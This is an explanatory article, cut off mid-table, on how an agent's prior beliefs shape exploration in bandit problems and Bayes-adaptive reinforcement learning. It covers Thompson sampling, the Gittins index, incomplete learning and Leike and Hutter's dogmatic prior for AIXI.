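# How an agent's prior beliefs shape which experiments it is willing to run

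## What are a prior, an experiment and exploration?

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives their consequences, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Many agents start without knowing how their surroundings work and can find out only by acting. They have to divide their efforts between what has worked so far and what might work better. How they divide them depends heavily on what they expected beforehand.

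A commuter's usual road gets her to work on time on six mornings in ten. She has driven it for years, so she is confident in that figure. A second road has just opened. It may be much better than the old one or much worse, and she gives each possibility some probability. Those probabilities are her *prior*. In general, an agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives, before acting in an environment, to the possible ways that environment works. If the commuter takes the new road and arrives late, she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of arriving late if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The revised probabilities are her *posterior*.

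Suppose her prior is that every on-time rate from zero to one is equally likely. She then expects the new road to succeed half the time, so the old road is the better choice for tomorrow morning. Taking it is *exploitation*, which means choosing the action that now looks best. But under the same prior there is a 40% chance that the new road is better than the old one, and if it is, she could benefit for years. Driving the new road to find out would be *exploration*, which means choosing an action at least partly to learn from its outcome.

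An *experiment* is any action from which the agent would learn something about its environment, whether or not the agent took it for that purpose. A commuter who expects the new road to succeed 70% of the time will take it because it looks best, so she runs an experiment without exploring. An observer could not distinguish her first move from that of a commuter who wanted the information.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

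The commuter faces a small *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so the options are called "arms". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an algorithm has K arms and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. It gets no information about the rewards the other arms would have given. The original application was medical trials, where each treatment is an arm and giving a patient one treatment does not show how another would have worked.

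*Regret* is the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best action. Writing μ* for the average reward of the best arm and μ(a) for that of arm a, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the new road's true on-time rate is 0.9, every morning on the old road adds 0.3 to the commuter's regret. She cannot calculate this herself, because regret depends on the true rate, which she does not know.

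In a bandit problem, today's choice has no effect on which choices are open tomorrow. In most real tasks it does, and researchers usually model these tasks as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the plain bandit as the special case in which the state never changes. With more than one state, an experiment can earn a poor reward and also move the agent to a worse state, sometimes one it cannot leave.

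The *horizon* is the number of further decisions the agent takes into account. A commuter who is moving house next week has little reason to test a new road, even a promising one. When there is no fixed end, designers often multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As Murphy notes, setting γ to 1 − 1/T makes an agent behave as if it expected to last about T steps, and an agent with γ = 0 considers only its next reward.

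### Four decision rules

What an agent tries depends on both its prior and its rule for turning probabilities into actions. Four such rules dominate the literature. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how much the choices they produce can differ given the same evidence. An agent has tried two actions a thousand times each and a third five times. Each trial either succeeds or fails, and the agent began by treating all success rates as equally likely.

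That prior is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They work like counts of successes and failures the agent has already seen, and the expected success rate is α/(α + β). Each new success adds one to α, and each new failure adds one to β. The uniform prior has α = β = 1, so two successes in five trials give α = 3, β = 4 and an expected success rate of 3/7.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
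|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Successes | 600 | 400 | 2 |
| Expected success rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Upper confidence bound (T = 10,000) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 2.32 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

The *greedy agent* takes the action with the highest expected reward and gives no weight to information. Here it picks action 1 and will almost certainly keep picking it. A common fix, ε-greedy, makes the agent choose at random in a small fraction ε of rounds, but it then tries action 2 as often as action 3, even though action 2 is almost certainly inferior and action 3 might not be.

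An *upper-confidence-bound rule* gives each action an optimistic score and chooses the action with the highest one. The score is the action's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the action is tried more often. In UCB1, the version that Slivkins presents, the bonus for an action with n trials is √(2 log T / n), which gives the figures in the table and makes the agent choose action 3. UCB1 uses no prior and starts by trying every action once, so a designer's pessimism about an action cannot keep the agent from trying it. Bayesian variants base the bonus on the spread of the posterior instead, so the prior affects which actions they choose.

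*Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. The agent therefore chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best, so it chooses action 3 in 18% of cases and action 2 almost never.

The *Bayes-optimal policy* is the way of acting with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, according to the agent's prior. It takes into account the value of information, which is the expected gain in later reward from knowing an experiment's outcome, so the agent must plan over its future beliefs. An agent following this policy takes action 1 when it has one decision left, but tries action 3 when it has very many left.

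Russo and colleagues compared greedy choice with Thompson sampling in ten thousand simulations of a thousand rounds each, with three arms that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and a uniform prior over each. By the end, Thompson sampling had settled on the best arm in the overwhelming majority of runs, but the greedy agent often had not. If the greedy agent tried the 70% arm first and succeeded twice, its estimate for that arm rose while its estimates for the other two stayed at 0.5. Further trials moved the first estimate towards 0.7, which was still higher than 0.5, so the agent kept choosing that arm. According to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound rule both keep regret to the order of √(KT log T) for K arms and T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

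Low regret is different from Bayes-optimality, however. Regret compares the agent with someone who knew the true environment from the start, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy performs best on average over the environments possible under the prior, weighted by their probability. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) warn in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* that both posterior sampling (Thompson sampling in a Markov decision process) and optimism can be far from Bayes-optimal. One reason is that an agent that samples one hypothesis and trusts it has no reason to gather information. For example, a driver who does this with hypotheses about where the roads lead will never stop to read a map, while a Bayes-optimal driver may stop because it takes its uncertainty about the roads into account.

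Murphy observes that if the agent can do its calculations exactly, the prior alone determines the optimal way to learn. If the prior is poor, the resulting policy is optimal by the agent's own expectations but may perform badly in practice.

### Watching and acting

A poor prior is a much smaller problem for a learner that only watches. Suppose the commuter's prior for the new road has α = 2 and β = 8, so she expects it to succeed one morning in five, but its true rate is 0.9. If a neighbour drives it daily and reports the result, her estimate will on average pass the old road's 0.6 after fourteen reports. If she has no neighbour and chooses greedily, she never drives the new road and her estimate stays at 0.2. A commuter who plans ahead will test it only if enough mornings remain for the possible gains to outweigh the late arrivals she expects.

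A passive observer with a wrong belief will sooner or later see evidence against it, but an acting agent's beliefs help determine which evidence it sees. This sets the subject apart from the ordinary study of prediction. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, from other machine learning by its reliance on data the agent gathers itself, so an agent that visits only a small part of its environment knows only that part.

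Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, formalize the contrast between predicting and acting. They describe an ideal predictor with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable pattern. The predictor makes a limited number of errors on any deterministic computable sequence, and replacing one universal prior with another changes that number only by a constant. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the same kind of prior to choose actions, but the guarantee doesn't hold for it. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it tak, but generally not of actions it doesn't take, and the bias of its prior "is retained indefinitely". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the consequence that AIXI never converges to acting optimally under a badly chosen universal prior.

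Less idealised agents are also at risk. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) explains that in a simple bandit, beliefs about an arm converge on its true average if agents choose it infinitely often. Otherwise, agents eventually stop getting new information about it. A single unlucky draw can cause this. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a greedy algorithm that gets 0 from the best arm and 1 from a worse one, then chooses the worse one forever. The same paper cites proofs that such failures remain reasonably likely even when the algorithm starts with many samples of each arm.

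However, an agent's choices don't limit what it learns when it would see the same evidence whatever it did. In Slivkins's example, an investor who buys one stock still sees the day's prices for all of them. Even an agent that only watches cannot correct a prior that gives the truth a probability of exactly zero, because updating by Bayes' rule always leaves a zero probability at zero.

### Written priors and implicit priors

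In the examples so far, a designer chose the prior and wrote it down. Fellows and colleagues list options that carry almost no information, encode optimism or pessimism about unknown states, or represent the worst case an agent could face. Russo and colleagues suggest that a commuter who knows the length of each road but not its traffic should centre her prior for each road's travel time on its length.

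An *implicit prior* is a set of expectations that a trained model shows in its behaviour although no one specified them. A network trained on thousands of mazes with the exit on the right will tend to go right first in a new maze. Murphy mentions that a Bayesian agent can get prior knowledge from experience with other tasks and from a language model.

We can inspect a written prior before the agent runs, but we have to infer an implicit one from what the agent does. That inference is unreliable, because an agent that never tries an option may expect little from it, have a short horizon, or follow something close to the greedy rule. Either kind of prior can be *misspecified*, meaning that it differs from the distribution the environments really come from.

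### Belief about danger and attitude to risk

An agent may also decline an experiment because it expects harm or because it dislikes uncertainty about harm, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an untried action brings a gain of 10 if it goes well and a loss of 100 if it goes badly. An agent that puts the chance of the bad outcome at 10% expects to lose 1 on average. It will refuse unless the information is worth more than that, even if it is not averse to risk. At 5% the expected result is a gain of 4.5, and an agent that simply maximises expected reward will go ahead. An agent that counts losses double gets −0.5 and may still refuse. Evidence that the action is safer than it seemed would change the mind of the agent that thought it dangerous, but the loss-averse agent's reluctance comes from its preferences, which evidence cannot correct.

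An agent's beliefs alone can make it extremely cautious. Leike and Hutter constructed a prior under which an agent that cares only about expected reward never explores as long as its current course of action yields tolerable reward.

The opposite failure is *dangerous probing*, which means running an experiment that could cause serious or irreversible harm, whatever the agent's reason for running it. An agent may do this because its prior gives too little probability to disaster, so the action looks harmless to it. It may also do so by chance. Amin and colleagues point out that random exploration can repeatedly select unsafe actions, which is a particular concern with robots. Or the agent may do so knowingly. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration built in so that its performance approaches the optimum on average in every computable environment, whatever its prior.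 To achieve this, it must take actions that it "itself knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

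## How does a Bayes-adaptive agent decide whether an experiment is worth its cost?

A *Bayes-adaptive agent* plans over its future beliefs as well as states of the world. It runs an experiment only when, under its prior, the expected gain in later reward exceeds the expected loss of immediate reward. Unlike BayesExp, it has no extra exploration built in. A two-armed bandit problem illustrates this decision rule.

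The familiar arm gives a reward of 1/2 on every pull. With probability p, the untried arm gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and otherwise it gives 0 on every pull, so one pull reveals which kind it is. The agent has T pulls left.

If the agent stays with the familiar arm, it collects T/2. If it tries the new arm, then with probability p it finds a good one, keeps pulling it and collects T. With probability 1 − p it gets nothing from that pull and returns to the familiar arm, which brings it (T − 1)/2 over the remaining pulls. Trying the new arm is therefore better when

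pT + (1 − p)(T − 1)/2 > T/2.

Doubling both sides and gathering the terms in p gives p(T + 1) > 1, or

p > 1/(T + 1).

With one pull left, the agent tries the arm only if p is above 1/2. The threshold falls to 1/11 with ten pulls left and 1/101 with a hundred, so with a hundred left the agent would try an arm even if it thought the arm was 98% likely to be worthless. The threshold would be higher if a bad arm did damage instead of paying nothing.

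An agent that is going to try the arm should do so immediately, because waiting leaves fewer pulls to use what it learns. The threshold rises as T falls, so an agent that declines at the start will never try the arm later. With a discount factor γ instead of a fixed end, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is again 1/101 when γ = 0.99.

### When information is free

The agent in this example may refuse to learn something useful because learning it uses up a pull. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent has no such reason to refuse free information. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

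The proof is short. Suppose an observation has several possible results e, and let U(a | e) be the expected utility of action a given result e. An agent that acts without looking must choose one action for all cases, so the best it can expect is

max over a of Σ P(e) · U(a | e).

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result and expects

Σ P(e) · [max over a of U(a | e)].

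For each result, the best action is at least as good as any action chosen in advance, so before its cost is subtracted, the experiment can't lower the agent's expected reward. It raises the expected reward if some possible result would make the agent abandon the action it would otherwise have taken.

Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule on evidence it is certain of. He also assumed that looking uses up nothing the agent values and does not change the facts that determine whether its actions succeed. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that update on uncertain evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision rules, the result does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that can only place p somewhere between 5% and 20%.

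The theorem also concerns only what the agent expects by its own probabilities, so free evidence can still mislead it in a particular case. For example, a commuter who hears that a neighbour arrived late by the new road may avoid that road even though it is excellent.

In the two-arm problem, we can separate the value of the information from the reward the agent gives up to get it. If the agent were told which kind of arm it faced, its expected total reward would rise by pT/2. If it finds out by pulling the arm, it loses 1/2 when the arm is bad, or (1 − p)/2 on average. With T = 10 and p = 0.1, the information is worth 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.45, so the agent pulls the arm. At p = 0.05, the information is worth 0.25 and the expected loss is 0.475, so the agent does not pull the arm, although it would still benefit from being told the answer.

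### Treating beliefs as part of the state

In that example, one pull removes all the agent's uncertainty. Most experiments only reduce it, so the value of running one depends on which experiments the agent would run afterwards. Researchers handle this by treating the agent's belief as part of its state.

Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, combined the physical state of a system with an "information pattern", the controller's current probabilities for the effects of its decisions. Later authors call this pair a *hyperstate*. Van Hee (1978) credits Bellman with observing that combining the two turns a decision problem with unknown rules into a larger problem with known rules. Martin (1967) wrote a book on the subject, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*. The modern name, *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, appears in the full title of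 Duff's (2002) doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning*.

In the commuter example, the old road succeeds on 60% of mornings, and the commuter starts with a uniform prior over the new road's success rate. She makes the same choice from the same house every day, so only her belief changes. Her hyperstate is therefore the pair of counts (α, β), which starts at (1, 1). In a maze, the hyperstate would also include her position.

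Driving the new road moves her to a new hyperstate. If she arrives on time, which has probability α/(α + β) under her current beliefs, she moves from (α, β) to (α + 1, β). Otherwise she moves to (α, β + 1). She does not know the road's true success rate, but she can calculate these probabilities from her beliefs. She can therefore plan as she would in an ordinary Markov decision process with known transition probabilities.

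Let V_T(s, b) be the highest total reward she can expect with T decisions left, when the world is in state s and her belief is b. The *Bellman equation* defines it in terms of the same quantity with one decision fewer:

V_T(s, b) = max over a of Σ P(s′, r | s, a, b) · [r + V_{T−1}(s′, b′)].

The sum runs over every pair of next state s′ and reward r. The probability P averages over the agent's hypotheses, weighted by b. The new belief b′ is the agent's posterior after seeing s′ and r, and V₀ is zero. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses a discounted version, in which the agent multiplies the value of the next hyperstate by γ.

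Suppose the commuter has two mornings left. If she tries the new road today, she expects 0.5 successes. If it succeeds, her estimate for it rises to 2/3 and she takes it again tomorrow. If it fails, she returns to the old road and expects 0.6. Each outcome has probability 0.5, so her expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.133, which is less than the 1.2 she expects from taking the old road twice. The table below repeats the calculation for longer horizons.

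| Mornings left | Old road throughout | New road first, then the best choice each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |

She tries the new road if she has four mornings left, but not if she has three. With a prior of α = β = 2, she would still expect the new road to succeed half the time, but she would be more confident in that estimate. One drive would change the estimate less, so she would gain less from it. Trying the new road with four mornings left would then be worth only 2.343, and she would stay on the old road.

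This calculation doesn't add a reward for exploring, although many other algorithms do. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, describes methods that give an agent a bonus for entering states it has seldom visited, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a bonus from the agent's current beliefs. The commuter needs no bonus because V_{T−1}(s′, b′) already includes the later rewards that a discovery would make possible. A badly chosen bonus could send her down the new road on her last morning before moving house, when she could no longer use what she learned.

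Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) point out in *Better Optimism By Bayes* that a Bayes-adaptive agent never labels an action as exploration or exploitation, though an observer might. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track who brakes a few times to find out how slippery it is, even though this slows her first lap. Her only aim is to minimise her total time given what she knows.

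### The Gittins index

With many untried arms, the hyperstate has to include a belief about each one, so the calculation soon becomes very large. John Gittins showed that in one important class of bandit problems the agent can score each arm separately and pull the one with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

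An arm's *Gittins index* is the fixed payment per pull that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment from the start and trying the arm with the freedom to switch to the payment later. For the untried arm of the two-arm problem, the index is

p/(1 − γ + γp).

With p = 0.1, the index is 0.1 when γ = 0, about 0.53 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.92 when γ = 0.99. An arm that the agent knows will pay 1 with probability 0.1 on each pull has the same expected payment, but its index is 0.1 for every γ because the agent has nothing to learn from it. The index therefore depends on the prior's spread as well as its mean.

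Scully and Terenin illustrate the index with a problem in which each experiment has an explicit price. An agent has an open box worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5. Each is otherwise empty. The agent may open both but can keep the contents of only one box.

If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which improves its expected result by 1, compared with 0.6 for box 2. Since it can open both, it should start with box 2 and open box 1 only if box 2 is empty. That plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. A closed box's index is the value G at which the expected excess of its contents over G equals the cost of opening it. The index is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so ranking the boxes by index also puts box 2 first.

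A modest change in the agent's probabilities can reverse its decision. If it gave box 2 a 1/10 rather than a 1/5 chance of containing 18, the box's index would fall from 13 to 8. That is less than the 10 the agent already has, so it would go from opening box 2 first to never opening it.

The Gittins index is exactly optimal only under restrictive conditions. Scully and Terenin cite Tor Lattimore as calling the setting where it works the "miraculous case". In the standard bandit version, the arms must be independent, no arm may change unless the agent pulls it, and the agent must discount future rewards at a constant rate. In a maze, moving left changes which rooms the agent can reach next, so the agent cannot score "left" and "right" as separate slot machines.

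### Two experiments with priors

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows et al., 2024) tests how an agent's belief about the penalty for an experiment affects how long it experiments. In the Tiger-Treasure task, the agent gains 10 if it opens the door hiding gold and loses 100 if it opens the door hiding a tiger. At first, it believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. It can experiment by listening as often as it likes before opening a door, and each time it gets an imperfect clue about where the tiger is.

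Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. If each clue were right 80% of the time, opening the favoured door after one clue would have an expected reward of −12. This would rise to 3.5 after two clues that agreed and 8.3 after three, before subtracting the penalty for listening.

The agent had to infer its rewards from demonstrations by an expert who already knew where the gold was. The expert never listened, so the demonstrations contained no evidence about the reward for listening. The researchers therefore expressed that reward as a fraction k of the best possible reward, gave the agent a uniform prior over k, and varied the prior's mean.

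As the mean rose towards 1, the agent listened longer and found the gold more often instead of the tiger. When the mean was exactly 1, it expected listening to be as rewarding as gold and never opened a door. The agent did not observe its rewards during the test, so it could not correct a mistaken belief about the reward for listening. In a larger maze, Vuorio and colleagues again found that some priors led to too much listening and others to too little, while a range of priors in between led to about as much as a hand-designed reward did.

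The mushroom task in *Better Optimism By Bayes* depends on a different belief, about how much the agent can learn about other mushrooms from eating one. The task uses a real dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, each with 22 attributes, such as colour and odour. The agent sees one mushroom at a time and can eat or ignore it. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5, eating a poisonous one loses 15, and ignoring one earns nothing. Since 51.8% are edible, a mushroom eaten at random loses about 4.6 on average.

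The agent assumed only that mushrooms came in an unknown number of types and that those of the same type tended to share attributes and edibility. It had no prior information about which were poisonous. Its prior was misspecified, because the data were not generated according to these assumptions. Even so, the Bayes-adaptive agent earned a positive return over 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.97, without any initial examples. Its prior let it apply the result of one tasting to other mushrooms that looked similar, which could make up for the expected loss from the tasting.

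Thompson sampling with the same prior earned less than the Bayes-adaptive agent. It improved greatly when it started with five or fifteen labelled mushrooms, but it still earned less than the Bayes-adaptive agent given the same examples. Guez and colleagues suspected that the sampling made it too optimistic, and they examined this in artificial tasks drawn from the prior.

In each of these tasks, the agent could try up to three arms or move on. The average reward from an untried arm was −0.8. When there were only a few types of task, the Bayes-adaptive agent accepted early losses and ended with a positive return. When almost every task was of a new type, it learned little it could reuse, so it skipped most tasks and its return was near zero.

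Thompson sampling kept trying arms in both conditions. Each arm had a 40% chance of paying a positive amount, so when the agent drew a random value for each of three arms, at least one looked profitable 78% of the time. The agent then pulled that arm, even when it could not use the result later. Both agents had the same correct prior, so the Bayes-adaptive agent's advantage here is strong evidence for the value of planning ahead. The mushroom result indicates that a rough prior can be good enough, although it comes from a single dataset.

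### Why agents have to approximate

The Bayes-adaptive agents in the mushroom experiments did not solve the Bellman equation exactly. With two states and two actions, an agent faces four combinations of action and next state at every step. A full plan for ten steps has about a million branches, and one for twenty has more than a trillion. Some branches lead to the same hyperstate, which saves work, but Duff still describes the number of hyperstates as growing exponentially with the horizon. According to van Hee, Martin's examples with two states and two actions were already very time-consuming in the 1960s. With a richer prior, computing each new posterior can also be intractable.

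Guez and colleagues used Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning. This algorithm draws many hypotheses from the posterior, simulates the consequences of different actions under each, and spends more simulations on the actions that look promising. With unlimited simulations, its choices become Bayes-optimal. Guez and colleagues ran 60,000 simulations per step in the artificial tasks.

With far fewer simulations, such a planner can miss an experiment that is worth running. In the two-arm problem with a hundred pulls left, an agent with p = 0.02 should try the new arm. But if it draws only thirty hypotheses, there is a 55% chance that the new arm is good in none of them, and then no simulation shows any benefit from trying it. Limiting how far ahead the planner looks has a similar effect. Hau and Abate explain that the standard algorithm assigns zero value to everything beyond its search limit.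 If that limit is ten pulls, the agent uses a threshold of 1/11 even when it has a hundred pulls left.

Thompson sampling skips this planning, so it can explore too much or too little. In the two-arm problem, it tries the new arm with probability p in every round, however many pulls remain. With p = 0.1, it has a 10% chance of wasting its last pull on the new arm. With a hundred pulls left, it should try the new arm immediately, but it has a 35% chance of still not having tried it after ten rounds.

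In problems with several states, Thompson sampling may also fail to finish an experiment it has started. Guez and colleagues describe an agent in the middle of a corridor that does not know which end holds a reward. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it keeps changing direction. When each end is ten steps away, it takes a hundred steps on average to reach one, while a Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and arrives in ten. Keeping each hypothesis for several steps avoids this back-and-forth. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy.

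In the simplest approximation, the agent replaces all its hypotheses with their average and plans as if its belief would never change. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this "mean MDP" approach as simple yet effective, since the agent still updates its belief after each real step and then plans again. In a bandit problem, however, planning with a fixed belief amounts to the greedy rule. In the two-arm problem, the agent tries the new arm only if p is above 1/2, however many pulls it has left.

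An agent that plans this way can get stuck, like the greedy commuter who never drives the new road. Duff and Barto quote a warning about this from a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues at MIT in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*.

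## How can a prior stop an agent from ever finding out that it is wrong?

A Bayes-adaptive agent that solves the Bellman equation exactly can also stop experimenting while its beliefs are wrong, even though it weighs every experiment correctly given those beliefs. The economist Michael Rothschild proved this in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974).

Rothschild's agent is a shop that can charge one of two prices. Each customer either buys or leaves, and the shop does not know how likely a sale is at either price. It has a prior over both probabilities, discounts future profit at a constant rate and follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Rothschild showed that the shop eventually settles on one price, and that with positive probability this is the less profitable one. Two shops with the same prior and the same true sale probabilities can permanently settle on different prices because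 their first few customers behaved differently.

The same thing can happen to the commuter. Suppose she discounts future mornings with γ = 0.9 and knows that the old road gets her to work on time on 60% of mornings. Under her uniform prior, the new road has a Gittins index of about 0.70, so she tries it. If she arrives late, the index falls to about 0.50 and she goes back to the old road. She learns nothing about the new road by driving the old one, so the index stays at 0.50 and she never tries the new road again. If the new road would in fact get her there on time on 90% of mornings, there is a 10% chance that she gives it up after one drive.

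With γ = 0.99, she would keep going after one late arrival but give up after two, so the chance of giving up within two drives would be 1%. For any γ below 1, some finite run of late arrivals pushes the index below 0.6, and any such run can happen.

Economists call this *incomplete learning*. *Bandit Social Learning* defines it as a positive probability that agents choose the best action only finitely often, even with unlimited time. Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended Rothschild's result to a much wider class of discounted bandit problems in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000).

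### The prior gap

There is a simple lower bound on how often this happens to greedy agents. *Bandit Social Learning* models customers who arrive one at a time, read every earlier review, choose one of two products and leave a review. Each customer picks the product that looks better and has no reason to explore for the sake of later customers, so together they behave like a single greedy agent.

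The products' average rewards, μ₁ and μ₂, lie between 0 and 1 and come from a prior that all the customers share. Product 1 looks better at the start by a margin Δ = E[μ₁ − μ₂], called the *prior gap*. The theorem is that, with probability at least Δ, nobody ever tries product 2.

The proof follows one quantity, Z, which is the customers' current estimate of μ₁ − μ₂. It starts at Δ, and customers keep choosing product 1 while it is positive. New reviews move Z up or down, but the expected change is always zero, because a Bayesian who expected her estimate to rise would already have raised it. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. By a standard result, the optional stopping theorem, the average of Z is still Δ if we stop the process at a moment that depends only on what has happened so far. Let us stop it when a customer first chooses product 2, or after the last round if nobody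 does. Then

Δ = P(tried) · E[Z | tried] + P(never tried) · E[Z | never tried].

A customer chooses product 2 only when Z is zero or negative, so the first term cannot be positive. Z cannot exceed 1, so the second term is at most P(never tried). Therefore P(never tried) is at least Δ.

The argument works for any prior, including one under which reviews of one product are informative about the other. The probability that customers never leave product 1 can be far above the bound. Suppose product 1 gives a reward of 1 every time with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives 0 every time, while product 2 has an expected reward of 0.5. The gap in prior expected reward is only 0.1, but customers stay with product 1 whenever its reward is 1, which has probability 0.6.

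Ignoring product 2 does no harm if it really is worse. The paper therefore adds a corollary for priors that leave a real chance of product 2 being excellent, whatever the quality of product 1. Under such a prior, expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round does not shrink as more customers arrive. For example, if product 2 has a uniform prior and product 1 a beta prior with α = 2 and β = 1, the paper's formula gives a minimum expected loss of only about 0.00004 per round.

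In this theorem the true rewards are drawn from the customers' prior, so customers fail because they are greedy, not because their prior is wrong. The paper also proves learning failures for customers whose beta priors are unrelated to the true rewards, and for customers who are pessimistic to any degree. But if a small fraction of customers are optimists who follow an upper-confidence-bound rule, they generate enough reviews of the better product to correct the rest.

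Learning can fail even when customers plan a little way ahead. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, each customer makes several choices in a row and so has a selfish reason to explore. Every choice of a product has a small cost, and customers may also skip a round. The paper proves that learning still fails with positive probability for any fixed number of choices per customer. It also cites settings in which greedy choice works well. For instance, if customers' circumstances differ enough, different products look best to different people, and the reviews cover all the products without anyone meaning to explore.

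### Self-confirming beliefs

A commuter who has given up on the new road may hold a badly wrong belief about it, yet she sees nothing that contradicts it. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) describes the same situation in games. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player chooses the best strategy given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything she observes while playing. But they may be wrong about how others would respond to moves she never makes.

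Suppose the employees of a firm all believe that their manager fires anyone who asks for a raise. Nobody asks, so nobody learns that the manager would have agreed. Staying quiet is sensible given the belief, and nothing that happens at work contradicts it. A Nash equilibrium rules out a false belief that keeps people from a better move, because it requires every player's strategy to be the best reply to what the others would actually do.

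Patience can prevent this. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, a companion paper from the same year, Fudenberg and Levine showed that players who live long enough and care enough about the future experiment so much that their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has a related result for Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. If each agent's prior gives some probability to the truth, their behaviour converges to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take.

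### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

One might hope that a broad enough prior would solve the problem. AIXI has about the broadest prior anyone has proposed. It gives a positive weight w(ν) to every computable environment ν and combines them into a mixture,

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν,

which serves as its forecast of what will follow any sequence of actions. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. It is therefore a Bayes-optimal agent with an enormous set of hypotheses. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

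A common prior gives each environment the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes that environment. This length depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter asked how much harm an unlucky choice of machine could do.

They began with an arbitrary computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and constructed an environment that enforces it. As long as the agent follows π, this environment produces observations and rewards exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ would. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". They then defined a new mixture,

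ξ′ = ½ · (punishing environment) + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows, and rescaling them gives 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Every computable environment still has a positive weight because ξ is part of the new mixture. This is the *dogmatic prior*.

While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged no matter how long the agent continues. But if it deviated from π once and received any reward above zero, the probability of the punishing environment would fall to zero.

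The remaining step is to show that the agent never departs from π. Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. Let v be the value of continuing to follow π. This value is the same under both parts of the mixture, because they agree as long as the agent follows π. With ε = 0.1, the comparison is as follows.

| | Weight | Value of obeying π | Value of departing from π |
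|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment | 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 | v | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091 | v | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | v | at most 0.091 |

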